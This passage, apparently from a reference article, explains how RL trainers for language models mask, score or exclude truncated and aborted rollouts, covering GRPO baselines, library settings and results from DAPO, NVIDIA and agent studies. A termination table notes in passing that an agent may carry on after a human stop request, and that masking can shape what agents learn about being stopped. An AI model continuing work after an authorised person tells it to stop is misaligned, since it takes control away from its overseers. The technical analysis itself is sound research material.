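# Loss masking of truncated and aborted rollouts in language-model reinforcement learning

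## How cut-off rollouts enter a reinforcement-learning update

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt is called a *rollout*. A rollout that runs over several turns and includes calls to tools, such as a search engine or a command line, is also called an *episode*.

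Many rollouts end before the model finishes. A *truncated* rollout ran out of a preset budget of tokens, turns or time. An *aborted* rollout was stopped by something outside the model for another reason, such as a crash or a scheduler's decision. *Loss masking* gives both kinds zero weight in the update, so a masked rollout's own text neither gains nor loses probability. Developers can instead score the cut-off attempt as a failure or give it a graded reward. They disagree about which is right, and their choice affects what the model learns about length and finishing. For agents, it may also affect what the model learns about being stopped.

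### Rewards and the policy gradient

The disagreement arose mostly in training with *verifiable rewards*, where a program grades the response, for example with a unit test or an exact-match check. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, contrasts it with preference tuning, where the judge is a learned model. The usual rule for mathematics is simple. *GRPO Trainer*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, gives an example function that searches the response for a boxed answer and returns 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it does not. The function gives no credit for intermediate steps, so a response that hits the token limit one line before its boxed answer scores 0, the same as a response that is wrong from the start.

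To turn rewards into a change of weights, the trainer treats the model as a *policy*, written π(y | x): the probability that the model produces response y to prompt x. The basic policy gradient is

∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where J is the expected reward, R is the reward of one response and E is the average over responses sampled from the model. For each sampled response the trainer works out which direction in weight space would make that response more likely, and multiplies this direction by the reward. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in the response gets the same multiplier, including those in passages that did nothing to earn the reward.

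In practice, trainers subtract a *baseline* from the reward, and the difference is called the *advantage*. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Subtracting a constant makes the estimate less noisy. It does not change the average direction of the update, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one and the average of ∇ log π is therefore zero. The baseline also gives cut-off rollouts a second way to influence training, because a rollout's reward may still enter the baseline for the others even when its own weight is zero.

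### The group baseline in GRPO

Most of the work on this question uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in the *DeepSeekMath* paper of 2024. The older method, PPO, trains a separate value function to help estimate advantages. GRPO does without it. The trainer samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. For response i with reward r_i the advantage is

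A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Many developers leave out the division by the standard deviation:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

Hugging Face's `scale_rewards=False` setting turns off division by the standard deviation, which Hugging Face says can introduce a bias between easy and hard questions. For example, if one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 0.875 without the division and about 2.47 with it. If four in eight are correct, each correct response gets 0.5 without the division and about 0.94 with it. The division therefore increases the weight of a lone success, relative to a success in the evenly split group, from 1.75 times to about 2.6 times.

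GRPO then puts the advantage into a clipped objective. For each token, the trainer computes the ratio of the current probability to the probability at sampling time, and clipping limits how much changing that ratio can improve the objective in a single batch. The advantage is the multiplier on each rollout, so anything that shifts the group mean shifts the multiplier on every rollout in the group.

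### Masks on tokens and masks on whole rollouts

Training software for agents routinely masks individual tokens. An agent's transcript mixes text that the model generated with text that tools returned, such as search results, error messages and file contents. The model did not generate the tool output, so the policy gradient has no term for it. Without the mask, training would raise or lower the probability of text that other programs produced.

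Libraries mark each token with a 0 or 1, or some equivalent, to record whether it counts toward the loss. Twinkle's *Multi-Turn Rollout*, a manual page for an agent-training toolkit, describes a loop that labels tool turns with −100, a value that common loss functions skip. Agent Lightning's *Adopting the Trajectory Level Aggregation for Faster Training* describes a library that, by default, turns an episode of N turns into N training samples. In each sample, only the newly generated reply has a mask of 1, and the earlier conversation serves only as context.

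The subject here is a mask on the whole rollout, a single 0 or 1 that multiplies the loss on everything the model wrote in that attempt. *CARM* (2026), a paper that masks responses for a purpose other than truncation, writes the resulting loss in a convenient general form:

loss = − ( Σ_i M_i Σ_t ℓ_i,t ) / ( Σ_i M_i T_i )

Here ℓ_i,t is the clipped term for token t of response i, T_i is the number of tokens in the response, and M_i is its mask. The clipped term contains the advantage. Setting M_i to 0 removes the response from both the sum in the numerator and the token count in the denominator. If every response in the batch has a mask of 0, the fraction is undefined, and *CARM* defines the loss as zero.

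The formula does not specify how the trainer computes the advantages inside ℓ_i,t. Two trainers can apply the same mask to the same rollouts and still produce different updates if only one includes the masked rollouts in the group mean.

### How a rollout can end

A rollout's *termination reason* is the recorded cause of its ending. Seven reasons cover most cases, and they differ in how much the model's behavior affects their likelihood.

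| Termination reason | What happens | Does the model's conduct affect its probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary finish | The model emits its end marker, replies without a further tool call, or submits its work | Yes, entirely |
| Token limit | The response reaches the maximum length | Yes. The developer sets the limit, but longer writing reaches it more often |
| Turn limit | The episode uses up its allowance of tool-calling turns | Yes. Needless or repeated calls use up turns |
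| Timeout | The clock runs out on the episode or on a tool call | Partly. The agent may start a slow command, but network delay and machine load count too |
| Container crash | The sandbox fails to start or dies during the work | Usually not, though an agent can exhaust memory or delete files that the sandbox needs |
| Scheduler abort | The training system cancels the rollout to free hardware or to begin the next update | Not directly. If the scheduler cancels whatever is still running, long rollouts are at greater risk |
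| Human stop request | An authorised person tells the agent to cease work | Sometimes. The person may be reacting to the agent's behaviour or may have unrelated reasons, and the agent can comply or carry on |

The last column matters because masking leaves the trainer with only the rollouts that were not cut off. If a failing disk aborts one rollout in twenty at random, the other nineteen are still a fair sample of the model's behavior, and masking the aborted one loses only a little data. A token limit removes long rollouts more often than short ones, so the remaining sample over-represents short rollouts. On a hard problem, the long rollouts it removes may include both the most careful reasoning and the most aimless repetition.

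Timeouts are hard to classify because a slow network and an agent that started an endless loop can produce the same log entry. BestHub's *The Bitter Lesson of Building Agentic RL in Terminal Environments*, a repost of an engineering account and so a weak source, describes one team's approach. The team replaces a rollout with a placeholder that carries no gradient if the sandbox was unavailable or failed to initialise. It drops rollouts that hit a tool timeout, but never more than half of all samples, to avoid filtering too much.

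Training systems also record these causes in different detail, and a trainer can treat two endings differently only if the system that ran the rollout distinguished them. Twinkle's loop ends at the length limit, after a reply with no tool calls, or at the maximum number of turns. The *agent workflow engine* in rLLM, another agent-training library, attaches a termination reason to every episode and handles errors separately from all other endings. *Trinity-RFT* (2025) presents a framework for training agents against live environments, with dedicated timeout, retry and skip mechanisms for failures of the environment or the agent.

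### One group of eight

This example uses one prompt and eight rollouts, the default group size in TRL. Three rollouts finish with the correct answer and receive a reward of 1, three finish with a wrong answer and receive 0, and two hit the token limit. Each advantage below is the rollout's reward minus the group mean, without division by the standard deviation.

Suppose first that the trainer gives truncated rollouts a reward of 0 and masks nothing. The rewards sum to 3, the baseline is 3/8 = 0.375, and each correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625. Wrong and truncated rollouts both have an advantage of −0.375, so the update treats truncation like a wrong answer.

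Under *loss-only masking*, cut-off rollouts contribute no gradient, but their rewards still count in the baseline for the others. The baseline stays at 0.375, and the finished rollouts keep their advantages of +0.625 and −0.375. Only the advantages of the two truncated rollouts change, from −0.375 to 0.

Under *full exclusion*, the trainer removes the cut-off rollout from both the gradient and the baseline. Six rollouts remain, three of them correct, so the baseline is 0.5. Correct answers get an advantage of +0.5 and wrong answers get −0.5.

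| Treatment of the two truncated rollouts | Baseline | Each correct rollout | Each wrong rollout | Each truncated rollout | Sum over the six finished rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as 0, no mask | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | +0.75 |
| Loss-only masking | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0 | +0.75 |
| Full exclusion | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | none | 0 |

The last column is 3 × 0.625 − 3 × 0.375 = +0.75 for the first two rows and 3 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0 for the third. Without a mask, the two truncated rollouts contribute −0.75, so the whole group sums to zero. Loss-only masking removes that −0.75 but keeps the +0.75, so it still favours finishing. The same is true of any group where the finished rollouts score higher on average than the cut-off ones.

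These conclusions do not depend on the scale of the reward. *DAPO* (2025), which named the masking of truncated rollouts "overlong filtering", assigns a reward of +1 to a correct answer and −1 to anything else. If truncated rollouts score −1, every figure in the table except the baselines doubles. Dividing by the standard deviation would multiply all the advantages in a row by the same positive number, so their signs would not change.

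Under loss-only masking, the push toward finishing depends on the truncated rollouts scoring 0, which they will not always do. Hugging Face's example function searches the whole text for a boxed answer, so a model that boxes the right answer and then keeps writing until it hits the limit would score 1. If one of the two truncated rollouts did that, the baseline would rise to 0.5 and the finished rollouts' advantages would sum to zero. If both did, the baseline would be 0.625 and the sum −0.75, a push against finishing. Full exclusion gives the same result in all these cases because it leaves the truncated scores out of the baseline.

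Full exclusion has a drawback on some prompts. If the group instead has three correct rollouts and five truncated ones, excluding the truncated rollouts leaves only rewards of 1. The baseline is then 1 and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from a prompt that it solved three times. Loss-only masking still gives each correct rollout an advantage of +0.625. This advantage rewards both answering correctly and finishing, and the two effects can't be separated using this group alone.

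### Settings in training libraries

TRL masks truncated completions from the loss when `mask_truncated_completions` is on, but it is off by default. Hugging Face says the setting keeps these completions from "being incorrectly penalized and introducing noise during training", and its *Paper Index*, which matches settings to published methods, lists it as the setting for overlong filtering. When it is off, a truncated response keeps whatever score the reward function returns.

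In a 2026 copy of Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the switch performs loss-only masking. The trainer counts a completion as truncated if its last token is neither an end-of-sequence nor a padding token, and multiplies that completion's mask by zero. In an agent run, it also zeroes the separate tool mask. It then computes rewards and takes the group mean over all completions, including the masked ones.

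TRL's truncation test checks only the final token, so an episode that uses up its tool-calling turns counts as complete if its last message is properly closed. TRL also lets a reward function return `None` for a sample to which it does not apply, but with the default way of combining rewards, this does not remove a crashed rollout from the group. The code adds up whatever scores exist, so a rollout with no scores gets a total of 0, which is included in the baseline.

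NeMo RL, NVIDIA's training library, arrives at the same treatment through a multiplication. As NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* explains, every training example carries a `loss_multiplier`, which the developer's data-processing code can set to 0 for an invalid sample. A second setting, `overlong_filtering`, is off by default. When a developer turns it on, the weight of sample i becomes

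m_i = loss_multiplier_i × (1 − truncated_i)

where truncated_i is 1 if the sample reached the maximum length without an end-of-text token. NVIDIA recommends the setting for long-form reasoning and mathematical proofs, where truncation is to be expected, and states outright that truncated samples stay in the batch for the baseline calculation. The walkthrough thus documents loss-only masking, where TRL's users have to find it in the code.

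The libraries divide the loss by different token counts. When NVIDIA's library averages the loss over tokens, it counts only unmasked tokens in valid responses. Hugging Face's trainer computes the token total for its default loss before it zeroes the truncated completions, so the divisor still includes their tokens. Suppose the six finished rollouts have 1,000 tokens each and the two truncated ones have 4,000 each. NVIDIA's library divides by 6,000 and Hugging Face's by 14,000, so each finished token weighs about 2.3 times as much in NVIDIA's. The choice of divisor doesn't change the signs of the advantages, but it does change the size of the loss, which matters when comparing masked runs across the two libraries.

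Neither switch fully excludes a rollout. For that, the trainer has to discard the rollout before it computes the group mean. In rLLM's *agent run format*, a developer can do this by replacing the function that sorts episodes into groups. The function accepts the episodes and an optional "compact filtering" configuration, and the developer can use each episode's termination reason to decide which episodes to include in the group comparison.

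## The case for masking truncated rollouts

Developers who mask truncated rollouts argue that hitting a token limit is weak evidence of bad reasoning. If the reasoning was sound up to the cutoff, scoring the response as a failure penalises good work. *DAPO*, a ByteDance-led paper, calls this reward noise and warns that such penalties can confuse the model about whether its reasoning was valid.

In the earlier group of eight, the two truncated rollouts that scored 0 each had an advantage of −0.375. Suppose one of them would have reached the correct answer with more tokens. It would then have scored 1, the baseline would have risen to 0.5, and its advantage would have been +0.5. In that case, the token limit changed the sign of the update on a correct line of reasoning.

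Scoring every truncated rollout as a failure mislabels those that would have ended correctly with more room. If p is the share of rollouts that hit the length limit, and q is the share of those that would have ended correctly, the mislabeled fraction of the batch is pq. Masking avoids these errors, but it gives up valid penalties on the remaining p(1 − q), which would have failed anyway. If p is 0.3 and q is 0.5, masking avoids errors on 15% of the batch and gives up valid penalties on another 15%. If q is only 0.1, it avoids errors on 3% and gives up valid penalties on 27%. The case for masking is therefore strongest when a tight limit cuts off many rollouts that would have succeeded.

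### The filter in DAPO

*DAPO* reports the best-known test of the mask. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers. Each batch had 512 prompts, with 16 responses sampled for each. *DAPO* measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition exam, and averaged it over 32 attempts. Plain GRPO, which gave truncated responses a punitive reward, reached 30%. Adding the mask, which *DAPO* calls overlong filtering, raised accuracy to 36%.

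Six points is just under two exam problems. It is the second-largest gain in the team's ablation table, after the eight points from dynamic sampling, which discards prompts that the model always or never solves. The table adds one technique at a time, starting with the filter, until the score reaches 50%. It therefore measures what the filter adds to plain GRPO, not what it would add to the finished recipe.

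The 50% result is poor evidence for masking because the finished recipe may not include the filter. A later row of the table adds soft overlong punishment, a penalty that grows as a response nears the length limit, and the training details give settings for that penalty but none for a mask. The published algorithm has no masking step, and its objective sums over every response in the group.

The team also plotted accuracy and entropy during training. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If it collapses, the model has largely stopped exploring, and if it climbs too high, the output tends toward gibberish and repetition. In the text, the team credits the filter with stabilising training and improving performance in these plots. In the caption, however, they attribute the change to "Overlong Reward Shaping", the paper's heading for the filter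 and the soft penalty together, so it is hard to tell from the curves what the filter did alone.

Elsewhere, the same paper gives a reason to doubt that q is high. In arguing for a loss that weights every token equally, it notes that excessively long responses often contain gibberish and repeated words, which it says plain GRPO penalises too weakly. Masking removes the penalty entirely when such a response reaches the length limit.

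### Why the length limit matters

If masking helps because it avoids penalizing sound but unfinished responses, it should help less as the token limit rises. Liu, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tested this in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. At each stage, they compared a run that masked truncated responses with a run that gave them a negative reward. Both runs started from the same checkpoint. From the second stage on, this was the model trained with masking in the previous stage.

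Masking helped noticeably at 8K and less at 16K. At 24K the two runs were nearly equal, and at 32K the run without the mask did better. The researchers say masking helped early on because about 30% of outputs ran past the limit at the start of the 8K stage, and penalising all of them added a lot of noise. At longer limits, fewer responses were truncated, so there was less noise to remove. At 32K, they say, the penalty itself helped by teaching the model to write more concisely and so finish within the budget.

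They then evaluated both final-stage models with a limit of 64K tokens to see whether the mask would help once the models could write longer responses.

| Benchmark | Masked, 32K output | Penalised, 32K output | Masked, 64K output | Penalised, 64K output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
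| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The longer output limit narrowed the gap on the two mathematics exams and left it at about three points on the newer coding set, so fitting inside 32K tokens can't be the whole reason the penalised model did better. The result also goes against the claim, made for the earlier coding model DeepCoder, that masking helps a model use longer outputs at evaluation.

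The mathematics gaps are small given the precision of the scores. Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score, averaged over 64 attempts, at 0.7 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 1.0, so a gap of 1.2 could easily be sampling error. The coding results, particularly those on the newer set, are stronger evidence for the reversal at 32K.

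Besides having different limits, the first stage used relatively simple questions, the third used about 2,500 hard ones, and by the fourth the model had been through several rounds of training. The training limit also rose to match the evaluation limit. During the 8K stage, a penalty discourages a 10,000-token solution that would fit within the 32K evaluation limit. In the last stage the two limits are the same, so a response that overruns in training would also have failed the standard evaluation. This change in the limits would favour masking early and penalising late even if the quality of the truncated responses never changed.

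The model seems to have learned to write shorter responses despite masking. During the 8K stage, the average response fell from more than 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 over the first 600 steps, which the researchers attribute to the limit. This decline probably happened under masking, because the checkpoint they carried forward from this stage came from masked training. Loss-only masking could produce the decline because it pushes the model toward finishing, but the paper does not specify whether the masked responses stayed in the baseline.

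The 8K benefit is not universal. The developers of Skywork-OR1, another reasoning model, saw no clear gain from masking at the same limit.

### What the truncated responses contain

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of training techniques by a group mostly at Alibaba, also found that the benefit of masking depends on the length limit. The group trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B with maximum lengths of 8K, 16K and 20K tokens. Each comparison began from the same initial model, which avoids the NVIDIA study's problem of changing checkpoints. Masking brought substantial gains at 8K and much smaller ones at 20K.

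The group then checked the truncated responses for repetition, using a rule-based method that worked backward from the cutoff. It classed a response as having failed to stop if the repetition passed a threshold. Repetitive or non-terminating output accounted for more of the truncation at 20K than at 8K, where the mask caught more responses that were long because the reasoning was long.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to estimating q, and it suggests that q falls as the limit rises. It is only a proxy, because a response can avoid repetition and still lead to a wrong answer. A direct measurement would require letting a sample of truncated responses continue past the limit and grading the results.

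The same analysis found a different kind of noise, in which some weaker models reached the right answer, kept writing aimlessly until the limit, and still got full marks from the rule-based grader. Liu and colleagues call these cases "ostensible positives". The truncated rollout with a boxed answer in the earlier example is one such case, where the mistake is rewarding the rollout rather than penalizing it. Without a mask, training would reinforce the aimless text along with the answer.

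That may help explain the changes in repetition. When the group trained the instruction-tuned model without a mask, the share of its truncated responses that were repetitive grew over time, a sign that the model was getting worse at ending its output. With the mask, the share dropped and stayed low. The researchers think the model had learned to distinguish completed responses from truncated ones. But because this is a share of truncated responses, it could also fall if other kinds of long response became more common.

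With the 20K limit, models trained with masking wrote longer responses than those trained without it, as expected when overrunning carries no direct penalty. With the 8K limit, they wrote shorter responses, which the Alibaba group attributes to an incentive toward conciseness.

The group left the filter out of its own recipe, Lite PPO, which combines two other techniques. On the base models, Lite PPO outperformed both GRPO and the full DAPO method. The researchers attribute part of the gain on their larger base model to dropping the filter, which they say tends to restrict small models' ability to produce long, complex answers. Lite PPO differs from DAPO in several other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's default limit of 8,192 tokens, which is close to the setting where the filter had helped most.

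### Coding agents and deliberate submission

*DeepSWE* (Together AI, 2025) describes a coding agent that Together AI and the Agentica project trained from Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 software tasks, using only reinforcement learning. The agent can run shell commands, search a codebase and edit files, and it calls a finish tool to declare the problem solved. The reward is 1 if its patch passes selected tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise.

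The team extended DAPO's filter into what it calls *compact filtering*, which masks an episode if it fills the context window, runs past 20 minutes, or reaches the maximum number of steps.

The team's first reason for masking is that an agent may stumble on a correct patch without recognising it. In the team's example, the agent has the right fix within ten steps and then starts patching random files. If the tests still pass when the budget runs out, a reward of 1 reinforces the random edits along with the fix. The team reports that such habits accumulate until the reward collapses. Restricting the reward to deliberate submissions gives the agent a reason to test its patch before calling the finish tool.

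This is a good argument against rewarding unsubmitted work, but it does not show that a mask is better than a score of 0, since both withhold the undeserved reward. In a group with some successes, a 0 makes the whole episode less likely, including the ten good steps, while a mask leaves its probability unchanged. Preferring the mask requires something like DAPO's argument that an unfinished attempt may contain work worth keeping.

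The gap between training and evaluation limits offers some support for masking. In rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example*, the training script uses a 16K-token context, while the evaluation script allows responses of up to 65,536 tokens. An episode that exhausts its context in training has used about a quarter of the space available at evaluation. Scoring it as a failure would discourage episodes of a length that evaluation allows.

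The team's second reason is that compact filtering reduces excessive thinking at each step and encourages reasoning spread over many steps. Shorter thoughts leave more of the context for later actions, which makes the agent more likely to submit within budget. During training, the average response became shorter while the number of steps rose. By the end, the agent used around 2,000 tokens on a step such as locating a bug and only 100 to 200 on routine ones. But Together AI shows no matching run without the filter, so other parts of the recipe, or the reward itself, might have produced the same pattern.

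The evidence on collapse is better because it includes a comparison with and without compact filtering, though that comparison used Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than the released 32B agent. The released agent solved 42.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, on its first attempt, up from 23% before training. But the team made seven changes to GRPO, including compact filtering, and we can't tell from the final score how much each one contributed.

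### Research agents and vision agents

Two smaller studies measured how removing the mask affects an agent's accuracy. In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching the web and reading pages, with a limit of eight tool-calling turns. Between 10% and 15% of the rollouts hit the turn or token limit without a valid final answer, and the researchers applied loss-only masking to these.

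The reward scale makes this choice matter a little more than usual. A well-formatted wrong answer scores 0, and a badly formatted one scores −0.2. If a rollout with no final answer counts as badly formatted, it lowers the baseline more than a well-formatted wrong answer does. For example, a group of 16 with seven perfect answers at 1.2, seven wrong ones at 0 and two unfinished rollouts at −0.2 has a baseline of 0.5, compared with 0.6 under full exclusion. Including the unfinished rollouts therefore raises the advantage of every finished answer, right or wrong, by 0.1 before any division by the standard deviation.

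When the model makes a malformed tool call, the same trainer stops the rollout at once and applies the −0.2 penalty with no mask. Both kinds of rollout end early, but Zeng and colleagues penalise the one that results from a specific, avoidable error by the model.

*IMAgent* (Dong, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to answer questions about several images at once. The agent can zoom in on part of an image or call up an earlier image again. The trainer masks any rollout that exceeds the maximum number of tool interactions, exceeds the maximum response length, or fails to give a final answer. The last condition can also cover rollouts that were not truncated, because a model can stop on its own without answering. The researchers say that training on these rollouts makes learning unstable and suppresses long sequences of tool use.

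Both teams retrained their agents without the mask, and Zeng's team counted the unfinished rollouts as negative examples. All scores in the table are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Study | Benchmark | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Multi-hop questions | 63.1 | 65.0 |
| | GPQA | 45.7 | 47.5 |
| | WebWalkerQA | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| | GAIA | 49.7 | 51.0 |
| Dong and colleagues | V* (single image) | 84.3 | 88.5 |
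| | MIFG-QA (several images) | 46.2 | 49.2 |
| | M4Bench (several images) | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| | Mantis (several images) | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| | BLINK (several images) | 56.7 | 56.4 |

The mask improved the research agent's results on all four measures. The paper's text reports a drop of 0.13 on GAIA without the mask, but the scores in its table differ by 0.013, or 1.3 points. Cutting the agent's turn limit from eight to six lowered its WebWalkerQA score by 1.8 points, while removing the mask lowered it by more than twice as much.

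The vision results fit their explanation less well. Dong and colleagues write that multi-image performance "drops sharply" without the mask, but the largest drop in the table is on V*, a single-image test. Among the multi-image sets, only MIFG-QA, which the team built, changed by more than about a point, and BLINK scored slightly higher without the mask. The finished agent also made little use of long tool sequences, averaging between 1.0 and 1.7 tool calls per question against a training limit of five. The mask may have helped mainly by removing overlong responses, which the researchers say typically came from repetitive output.

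### Many evaluations, few training runs

Most of these scores are averages over many attempts by one trained model (32 in DAPO, up to 64 in the NVIDIA study and 16 for the DeepSWE agent). Averaging reduces the luck involved in sampling answers, but it does not measure how much the result would change if the developers trained the model again. The DAPO team warns that small differences in starting conditions can grow into large differences in outcome, yet none of the mask comparisons includes a spread over repeated training runs. The shaded bands in the Alibaba study show how much each smoothed curve fluctuates during training, not how much results vary between runs.

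The best-supported result is that masking helps under a tight limit and loses its value as the limit loosens, because the NVIDIA and Alibaba groups found this separately with different models and training software. The agent studies also report gains of a few points on particular benchmarks and, in the DeepSWE ablation, some protection against collapse. When the papers describe the alternative to masking, it is usually to give every truncated rollout the same failure score. None of them compares loss-only masking with full exclusion, so they don't show whether truncated rollouts should stay in the baseline.

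## The case for counting truncated rollouts as failures

A deployed model also has a token limit. If it reaches that limit before finishing, the user gets an incomplete answer or none, however good the reasoning was. Opponents of masking argue that training should therefore treat an overrun as a failure. *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* (kalomaze, 2026) calls the mask an anti-pattern because it makes training differ systematically from use. Users still receive the long or repetitive responses that a trainer can discard.

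A masked response contributes no gradient of its own, so the update does not directly make such responses rarer. As kalomaze puts it, "Masking does not induce pressure. It is the absence of pressure." Long responses may still become rarer if shorter ones happen to score better, but on another task, response length might stay the same or grow under the same mask.

kalomaze also objects to how people describe DAPO. The documentation for verl, an open-source training library, states that most of DAPO's experiments, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering because it "somehow" overlapped with the soft overlong punishment. If that is right, the mask played no part in the 50% result. kalomaze finds the word "overlapping" misleading, because the punishment lowers the reward of long responses while the mask only removes them from the update. A team could use both and hope that the punishment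 shortens responses until the mask rarely applies. kalomaze accepts that this could work, but warns that the punishment may be too weak, and that many public implementations of DAPO keep the mask and skip the punishment.

The argument is weaker when the training limit is lower than the deployed one. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a trainer that cuts responses at L tokens can still get an unbiased gradient estimate, but for performance under an L-token limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the developer wants the model to do well under that limit.

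### Open-R1's falling evaluations

kalomaze's main example is Open-R1, a Hugging Face project that set out to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning models in public. The project's log, by lewtun (2025), in *[Experiment] Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1*, describes early runs with Qwen2.5-7B in which ordinary GRPO became unstable and the responses grew extremely long midway through training. The team suspected the truncated responses and began masking them.

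They tested the mask on runs that reused each batch for four updates instead of one. Reusing a batch speeds up learning but moves the model further from the version that produced the samples. These runs were unstable without the mask and mostly stable with it, although on some prompts the model still produced endless strings of unrelated words. By 11 April 2025, they described overlong filtering in the log as essential to stability.

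The same entry reported a new problem. In a run with the filter on about 20,000 prompts from the Big-Math dataset, the training reward rose, but scores on two mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, rose and then fell. The team thought the most likely cause was a mismatch in difficulty or type between the training problems and the tests. kalomaze suspects the mask, because harder problems usually need longer reasoning. A filter on length therefore removes more attempts at hard problems than at easy ones, and the model may get worse at the hard ones.

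kalomaze says that there are too many confounding variables to prove this, and some of the log's evidence favours the team's explanation. When lewtun removed the easier problems from the training set, test scores improved and the collapse became milder. With DAPO's mathematics dataset, reward and test scores rose together. If those runs kept the filter, it can't have been the whole cause, because harder problems produced longer responses and should have made any harm from the filter worse.

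According to a later comment from the project, which kalomaze quotes, the collapse went away when the batch grew from 32 prompts to 128. But in kalomaze's reading of the accompanying AIME 2024 curves, the run with 64 prompts held up and the run with 128 seemed to be starting to fall, so a larger batch did not steadily improve stability. The log compares stability, but not test scores, with and without the mask. It is good evidence that masking can steady a run, but weak evidence about what caused the falling scores.

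### What each treatment optimises

Writing each treatment as an objective makes the dispute easier to judge. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the current model produces response y, and let R be the reward of the response. Let C be the event that the response finishes within the limit, which has probability P(C). The *completion-conditional reward*, E[R | C], is the expected reward among finished responses.

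If truncated responses score 0, only finished ones add to the expected reward J:

J = E[R] = P(C) · E[R | C]

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu et al., 2025) uses this identity, averaged over prompts, to explain how accuracy rises under a short limit. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, E[R | C] is the accuracy among finished answers. Training can therefore raise J by making the model finish more often or making its finished answers more accurate.

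Full exclusion optimises only E[R | C], the expected reward on completed responses. Suppose one model finishes 90% of its responses and gets 60% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 54%. Another finishes 20% and gets 90% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 18%. The first model scores higher if truncated responses count as 0, but the second scores higher if they are excluded.

Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, prove that full exclusion does maximise E[R | C]. The proof starts from the distribution of finished responses. Among these, response y has probability π(y) / P(C), so its log-probability is log π(y) − log P(C). Applying the ordinary policy gradient to this distribution gives

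∇E[R | C] = E[ R · ∇ log π(y) | C ] − E[R | C] · ∇ log P(C)

The average gradient of a log-probability is zero under its own distribution, as with the baseline in ordinary training. Here that means

E[ ∇ log π(y) | C ] = ∇ log P(C)

Now take a trainer that masks truncated rollouts and subtracts some baseline b from the reward of the finished ones. Combining the two equations gives its average update per finished rollout:

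E[ (R − b) · ∇ log π(y) | C ] = ∇E[R | C] + ( E[R | C] − b ) · ∇ log P(C)

Moving the weights along ∇ log P(C) makes finishing more likely. The multiplier on this vector depends on the baseline, which differs between the two kinds of masking.

With full exclusion, the baseline is the average reward of finished rollouts, V_filt = E[R | C], so the multiplier is zero and the update is exactly ∇E[R | C]. This objective does not reward finishing for its own sake, and it can even favour truncation, because a wrong answer lowers the average if the rollout finishes but is excluded if it runs to the limit. Suppose that of 100 rollouts, 40 are right, 40 are wrong and 20 hit the limit, so E[R | C] is 40/80 = 0.5. If 30 of the wrong ones ran to the limit instead, E[R | C] would rise to 40/50 = 0.8, although the model would still have solved the problem only 40 times.

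With loss-only masking, the baseline is the average over all rollouts, V_full = E[R]. The update becomes

∇E[R | C] + (V_filt − V_full) · ∇ log P(C)

The second term is the push toward finishing from the group of eight, and it again depends on finished rollouts scoring higher on average than truncated ones. If truncated rollouts score 0, then V_full = P(C) · V_filt, and the multiplier is (1 − P(C)) · V_filt. Without a mask, the gradient of J on the same per-finished-rollout scale is

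∇J / P(C) = ∇E[R | C] + V_filt · ∇ log P(C)

Loss-only masking therefore keeps a fraction of the push toward finishing equal to the truncation rate, 1 − P(C). The mask removes the rest, which would have come from the negative advantages of the truncated rollouts.

| Treatment | Average update per finished rollout | Push toward finishing kept when 40% are truncated | When 5% are truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
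| Scored as 0, no mask | ∇V_filt + V_filt · ∇ log P(C) | 100% | 100% |
| Loss-only masking | ∇V_filt + (V_filt − V_full) · ∇ log P(C) | 40% | 5% |
| Full exclusion | ∇V_filt | 0% | 0% |

This weakens one of kalomaze's complaints, that DAPO-style masking is inconsistent because it keeps the long samples in the baseline but otherwise ignores them. Keeping them in the baseline is the only part of the masked update that still pushes the model directly toward finishing, so removing them to fix the inconsistency would also remove that pressure.

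A paper's description of its method can leave unclear which version of masking it uses. *Video-o3* (2026), which covers multi-turn question answering about long videos, sets the advantage to 0 for any rollout that exceeds its context or turn limit. It describes these rollouts as effectively excluded from optimisation, but its equations take the group mean over every rollout, so the method is loss-only masking. It divides the loss by the number of unmasked rollouts, which matches the average over finished responses used above.

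### When the difference is small

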